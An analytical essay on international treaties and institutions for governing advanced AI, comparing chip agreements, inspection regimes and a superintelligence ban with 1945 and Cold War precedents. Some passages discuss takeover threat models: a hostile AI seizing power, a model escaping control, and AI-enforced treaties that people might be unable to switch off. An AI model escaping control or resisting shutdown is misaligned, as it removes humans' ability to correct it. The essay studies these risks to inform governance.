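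Drafts of an AI treaty exist too. Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have written fifteen articles of treaty text with a commentary on each. Pasvolsky and Keynes were in a stronger position because they worked for governments that meant to use their drafts. The United States and the Soviet Union offered each other treaties on atomic energy in 1946, but neither Washington nor Beijing is publicly known to have made the other such an offer on advanced AI.

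A domestic coalition is only beginning to form. An American treaty on AI would need the approval of two thirds of the Senate, which approved the UN Charter almost unanimously. Trump opposes international regulation, although several leading companies now want national laws. A president might be able to avoid a vote in Congress, as Truman did when he brought the 1947 tariff agreement into force under powers he already had. Presidents already control exports of advanced chips, so an agreement on chips could start the same way. But the next president can undo what a president does alone. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of some advanced models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. As Chesterman notes, the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

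The wartime alliance is harder to replace. The United States and Britain needed the Red Army when they bargained with Stalin over the veto. The United States and China have no common enemy, only a trade truce that runs until January. Scher and colleagues hope that fear of superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at every mental task, will unite them, but a threat that may exist in a few years is less persuasive than the German army was in 1944. Cooperation on safety can also expose secrets. According to Hatz, Jeffrey Ding found that when the United States tried to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, the more complex technologies required closer cooperation and more trust.

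Diplomacy may also be too slow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three every year, because researchers find better methods. The four powers took twenty months to get from their Moscow declaration to a signed Charter, and governments took ten years to get from Ireland's first proposal to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At that rate, the operations needed would fall over the two periods by factors of

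$$3^{20/12}\approx 6\qquad\text{and}\qquad 3^{10}\approx 59{,}000.$$

A numerical limit proposed at the start of a ten-year negotiation would be useless by the end. This is less of a problem for an institution that can revise its own rules, as the civil aviation organisation can. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a technical director could change a limit immediately in urgent cases, and the change could stand for up to thirty days before the leading governments had to approve it.

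### Companies that make the decisions

Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, suggests that the most important divide in AI is between governments and companies, more than between East and West or North and South. By 2022 companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models Stanford University tracked. In 2021 the American government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, about as much as Google spent on its subsidiary DeepMind alone.

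DuPont built and ran the plant that made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, but it worked under contract and the government decided what the plant was for. AI companies themselves decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. If two governments agreed on limits, each would therefore need laws to make its companies comply. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members promise to bring their laws on digital technology into line with human-rights law but only "call on" companies to respect the same principles.

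Chesterman compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, which had its own army in the early nineteenth century. A government can take such power back, as Parliament did when it ended the company's rule in India in 1858, after a rebellion. AI companies have no armies, and they need chips, electricity and customers that governments can cut off. Chesterman accepts that states keep these powers. So far, lack of will has kept states from using them more than lack of means has, and the East India Company's history suggests that it may take a crisis to change that.

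### Does change need a catastrophe?

In his later essay on global AI governance, Chesterman writes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League followed the First World War and the United Nations the Second, and he traces the International Atomic Energy Agency back to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He also mentions the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a case of swift action without a disaster on that scale, and calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

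In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. When they signed, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss, and no large group of people was known to have been harmed. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. Every member of the UN has since joined.

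The Montreal Protocol had favourable conditions. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest of them, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. It expected American regulation and wanted its foreign competitors to face the same rules. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. They could also tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a vote that bound all members, without new ratifications.

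Anthropic and OpenAI are now in a position somewhat like DuPont's, since each would rather slow down under a law than do so alone. But CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, and the company was developing substitutes it could sell. Advanced models are most of what Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and neither has a safer product that would earn as much.

Other dangers and disasters have had very different results.

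| Event | Harm | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Near miss | Hotline and partial test ban within a year |
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Near miss, kept secret | Nothing |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Deaths and contamination across Europe | Treaties on warning and assistance in five months |
| Norwegian research rocket, 1995 | Near miss | Joint warning centre agreed in 2000, never opened |
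| Financial crisis, 2008 | Worldwide recession | More money for the Fund and stricter banking standards |
| Covid-19, from 2019 | At least 7 million deaths | Pandemic agreement in 2025, with a key annex left for later |

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The public did not hear about the incident until the 1990s and so could not put pressure on anyone at the time. A near miss with AI inside a company could also stay hidden unless the law required the company to report it.

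The size of a disaster is a poor predictor of how governments will respond. Covid-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl, but governments took more than five years to adopt an agreement on pandemics, and they left out the terms for sharing samples of dangerous germs. Chesterman points out that action on the climate crisis remains difficult despite fairly clear scientific agreement about the problem.

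The quick responses had narrow aims and existing texts to work from. In Soifer's terms, the productive conditions were in place before each shock. A draft of the partial test ban existed before the missile crisis. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents before Chernobyl. Governments had signed a general convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

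These cases show that specialised rules can emerge without a catastrophe, but they are only a selection, so they don't show how often a crisis leads to reform. Chesterman's claim is stronger for general orders such as the League and the UN, all of which followed great wars, though there have been few of them.

Chernobyl may be the closest precedent for AI. The Soviet government said nothing for two days, until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. The treaty that followed required members to warn others quickly of an accident that could send radiation across a border. Amodei and several Chinese experts already want mandatory reporting of AI incidents, so after a comparable AI accident, the idea would already have supporters in both the United States and China.

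### A disaster too large to build on

Waiting for such an accident is risky because nobody can choose its size. The Second World War left the United States with its factories and government intact, but Scher and colleagues argue that a hostile AI strong enough to take power would leave no chance to correct the mistake. Developers can learn from failures only while their systems are too weak to take power. After that, they would have to rely on safety methods that nobody had been able to test on systems that capable.

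If there were a 70 per cent chance that the first great AI disaster left several governments able to act, and a 40 per cent chance that they then agreed on good rules, waiting for the disaster would succeed 28 per cent of the time, and many people would die even when it did. Waiting also makes AI harder to control. Chesterman cites David Collingridge's 1980 observation that a technology is easiest to regulate while it is new, but that by the time its harms are clear, too many people depend on it for regulation to be easy.

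A disaster or a race could instead leave one winner. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that if AI speeds up its own development, even a small lead could quickly become decisive. The winner might then have no reason to found a settlement like that of 1945. In Ikenberry's account, victors bind themselves because their lead may shrink and ruling by force drains their resources. A government with a growing lead and an army of obedient machines would not have to worry about either. Ikenberry expected a larger lead to produce a stronger settlement, but a large enough lead may produce a weaker one.

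### Copying the old institutions

Most proposals for governing AI borrow from an existing institution or an earlier plan.

| Model | What inspectors would check | Who would have to agree | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic agency | Large data centres and the training done in them | Countries that host the leading developers | A thief can copy a model without leaving a gap in the accounts |
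| Non-proliferation treaty | Where advanced chips are and who holds them | The few countries that make them | Excluded countries have reason to make their own |
| International monopoly | That nobody trains powerful models outside a shared project | Every country able to train them | Whoever runs the project could dominate everyone else |
| Aviation body | Each country's rules and regulators | As many countries as want to join | A leading country may gain more by staying out |
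| Treaty to halt superintelligence | Chips, training and research | The United States and China first | It would allow preventive attacks |

Belfield's version of an atomic agency would set safety standards, check that developers met them and help other countries benefit from AI. He points to the hardware that AI needs in answer to the complaint that software is too intangible to inspect. A new data centre built for the largest training run possible in 2030 would be hard to hide, because on the estimates he uses it would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses.

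A finished model is much easier to hide. Nuclear inspectors can detect a theft because material goes missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an audit like the one for plutonium would not reveal it. Belfield also thinks such an agency would probably not include China. Without China, it could raise standards among America's allies but could not tell Washington what its main rival was doing. He planned to build the agency out of the AI summits, which have since turned to other subjects.

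His second proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, copies the article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that requires exporters to insist on safeguards. Countries would have to meet the agency's standards before they could import large numbers of advanced chips. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could start it alone, since they control the key steps in production. Advanced chips are also hard to stockpile, because newer ones soon outclass them.

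The sellers could check where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most

$$\frac{300{,}000\times 0.010}{2}=1{,}500\ \text{kilometres}$$

away. Belfield writes that a chip diverted from Europe to China would answer a few microseconds late. The real delay would be more than 50 milliseconds, thousands of times longer, so the check is easier than he suggests.

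The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with nuclear energy to the countries it restricted, and the Soviet Union was one of its sponsors. A chip agreement that excluded China would give it another reason to build its own supply, and each Chinese success would reduce the sellers' leverage. Belfield replies that American export controls already deny China access, whereas his agreement would give it a way to regain it. That is a fair point, but China would have to accept inspection by a group whose rules it did not help write.

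An international monopoly would revive the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. Hatz describes such a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues, who admit that it would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent. Belfield suggests a less ambitious joint project of the American government, its allies and companies. It would begin with a pilot, then absorb the other projects, and seek agreements with adversaries last. Moscow rejected a similar sequence in 1946. A rival would have to trust a project that had grown as strong as possible before opening negotiations.

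The aviation model requires much less. Belfield summarises a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues in which an international organisation would certify countries instead of individual companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check that the government did so properly. Members could enforce this by refusing AI products from uncertified countries, just as countries may refuse foreign aircraft that don't meet minimum standards.

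Common rules could work well for ordinary products, where a company wants access to many markets and gains little from breaking them. They are less suited to a race for military power, in which a country that ignores a limit on training may get a better model. A country could also follow the rules for products it sells while breaking them in a laboratory that sells nothing.

### Halting superintelligence

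Scher and colleagues propose stopping dangerous development until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Belfield puts the training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at twenty times that figure. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with computing power equal to more than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the equipment in a monitored building.

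A set of sixteen such chips can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. If it ran perfectly, it would reach the banned level in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1.6\times 10^{16}}\approx 6.3\times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or two years. That is slow enough to discourage a secret programme. But if training methods kept improving by a factor of three a year, the same result would take 81 times fewer operations after four years, and the sixteen chips could achieve it in nine days. The draft therefore also bans research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as the design of more efficient chips. Inspectors could interview researchers, and member countries would protect people who reported violations.

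The United States and China would form an executive council and could later admit others. Each could veto any decision, and the council could amend the treaty without a vote of the other members. That would give the rest of the world less say than it had in 1945, when an amendment to the UN Charter needed the approval of two thirds of all members as well as the great powers.

A country could withdraw from the draft agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. After it left, any member could attack it if there was credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. The draft permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, even against countries that never joined.

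Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, and cite the 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites among their precedents. But Article 51 requires an armed attack, and Article 103 gives the Charter priority over any other treaty, so two governments could not agree by treaty to a right to use force without one. Iran is also a discouraging example, because it restricted inspections after the bombing. Scher and colleagues can reply that a treaty not backed by force would not stop a determined government, and they cite North Korea, whose nuclear programme sanctions failed to stop.

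They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and suggest working toward one in stages. The second stage includes secure communication between American and Chinese officials. The unfinished incident channel of September 2026 would fit in that stage.

### Treaties that machines enforce

The institutions of 1945 depend on people to keep them going, and people can change their minds. MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence could remove this dependence, drawing on a longer paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Suppose one government or alliance dominated the world and wanted to preserve a constitution forever. It could train an AI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. Police and military machines would obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building machines that did not. Copies of the AI would be stored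 in many places so that it could survive an attack on any one place. The government could also periodically reload the original version to check that later ones had kept the same goals.

MacAskill thinks two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way. Each would need to verify that the other's military and police machines would obey it, which would require understanding AI systems much better than anyone does now.

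Such a treaty could have solved the 1946 problem of who would move first. If each side could have inspected a machine bound to complete the plan, the chance *p* that the other side would finish it would have been close to 1, and large concessions would have been much safer.

An AI built to enforce an agreement could also preserve its mistakes. If one had enforced the Charter literally since 1945, it might have stopped the invasions of Iraq and Ukraine. It might also have treated every abstention by a permanent member as a veto, kept China's seat for the government in Taiwan and forbidden peacekeeping forces. Governments have kept the Charter usable partly by reading it in ways its drafters might not have accepted. MacAskill compares reloading the original AI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Consulting the Charter's drafters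 in the same way would have included consulting men who expected to go on ruling colonies.

Power might also become permanent one step at a time. MacAskill imagines leaders who are secure for ten years and use the time to secure the next twenty, then the forty after that. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Say that their chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one. Their chance of never losing it is then

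$$0.9\times 0.95\times 0.975\times 0.9875\times\cdots\approx 0.81.$$

Lieberson's argument that any institution will probably fail over enough years doesn't apply here, because the risk shrinks as fast as the periods grow.

The argument depends on several things that may not happen. People would have to learn how to give an AI a fixed goal, which Scher and colleagues say nobody can do reliably today. A treaty that relied on an AI with slightly wrong goals would bring about the danger they want to avoid. The machines might also break down or interpret the treaty in ways nobody intended. But governments that succeeded could make their choices last far longer than any institution founded in 1945, so they would need to be more careful about what they made permanent.

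### How long a promise should last

An expiry date on a limit on AI lets people correct a mistake, but it also weakens the commitment. A country that expects the limit to end in five years may spend those years preparing to race, and its rival will prepare in turn. Preparing would be difficult under Belfield's agreement, because stockpiled chips would soon be out of date. Under the treaty to halt superintelligence, a hidden stockpile would stay useful because the treaty bans better chips.

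The default outcome when governments cannot agree therefore matters a great deal. Deadlock ended New START but leaves the UN Charter unchanged. The 2015 procedure on Iran was deliberately designed so that sanctions would return by default and no veto could block them.

Drafters could decide whether each part of a treaty should continue or lapse by default by asking whether it would be worse to end it too early or keep it too long. A limit on the most dangerous training could continue until the members agreed to lift it, because a model that escapes control may be impossible to recall. Special powers, such as closer surveillance or the use of force, could lapse unless the members renewed them. Scher and colleagues treat their technical director's emergency changes this way, ending them after thirty days unless the council approves them. Their draft sets no such time limit on the right to attack.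 It provides for a review conference every three years, but either Washington or Beijing could block any change.

A single government could demand concessions each time a power came up for renewal. Less frequent renewals would give governments fewer chances to do this but would leave a bad rule in force for longer.

MacAskill thinks some AI-enforced treaties would be worth having because they could prevent wars, and that these need not last forever. But an expiry date works only if people can still switch off the enforcing AI when the date arrives. Governments would have to keep that ability out of the AI's control from the start, and a government that could switch off the AI at the end might also do so early.
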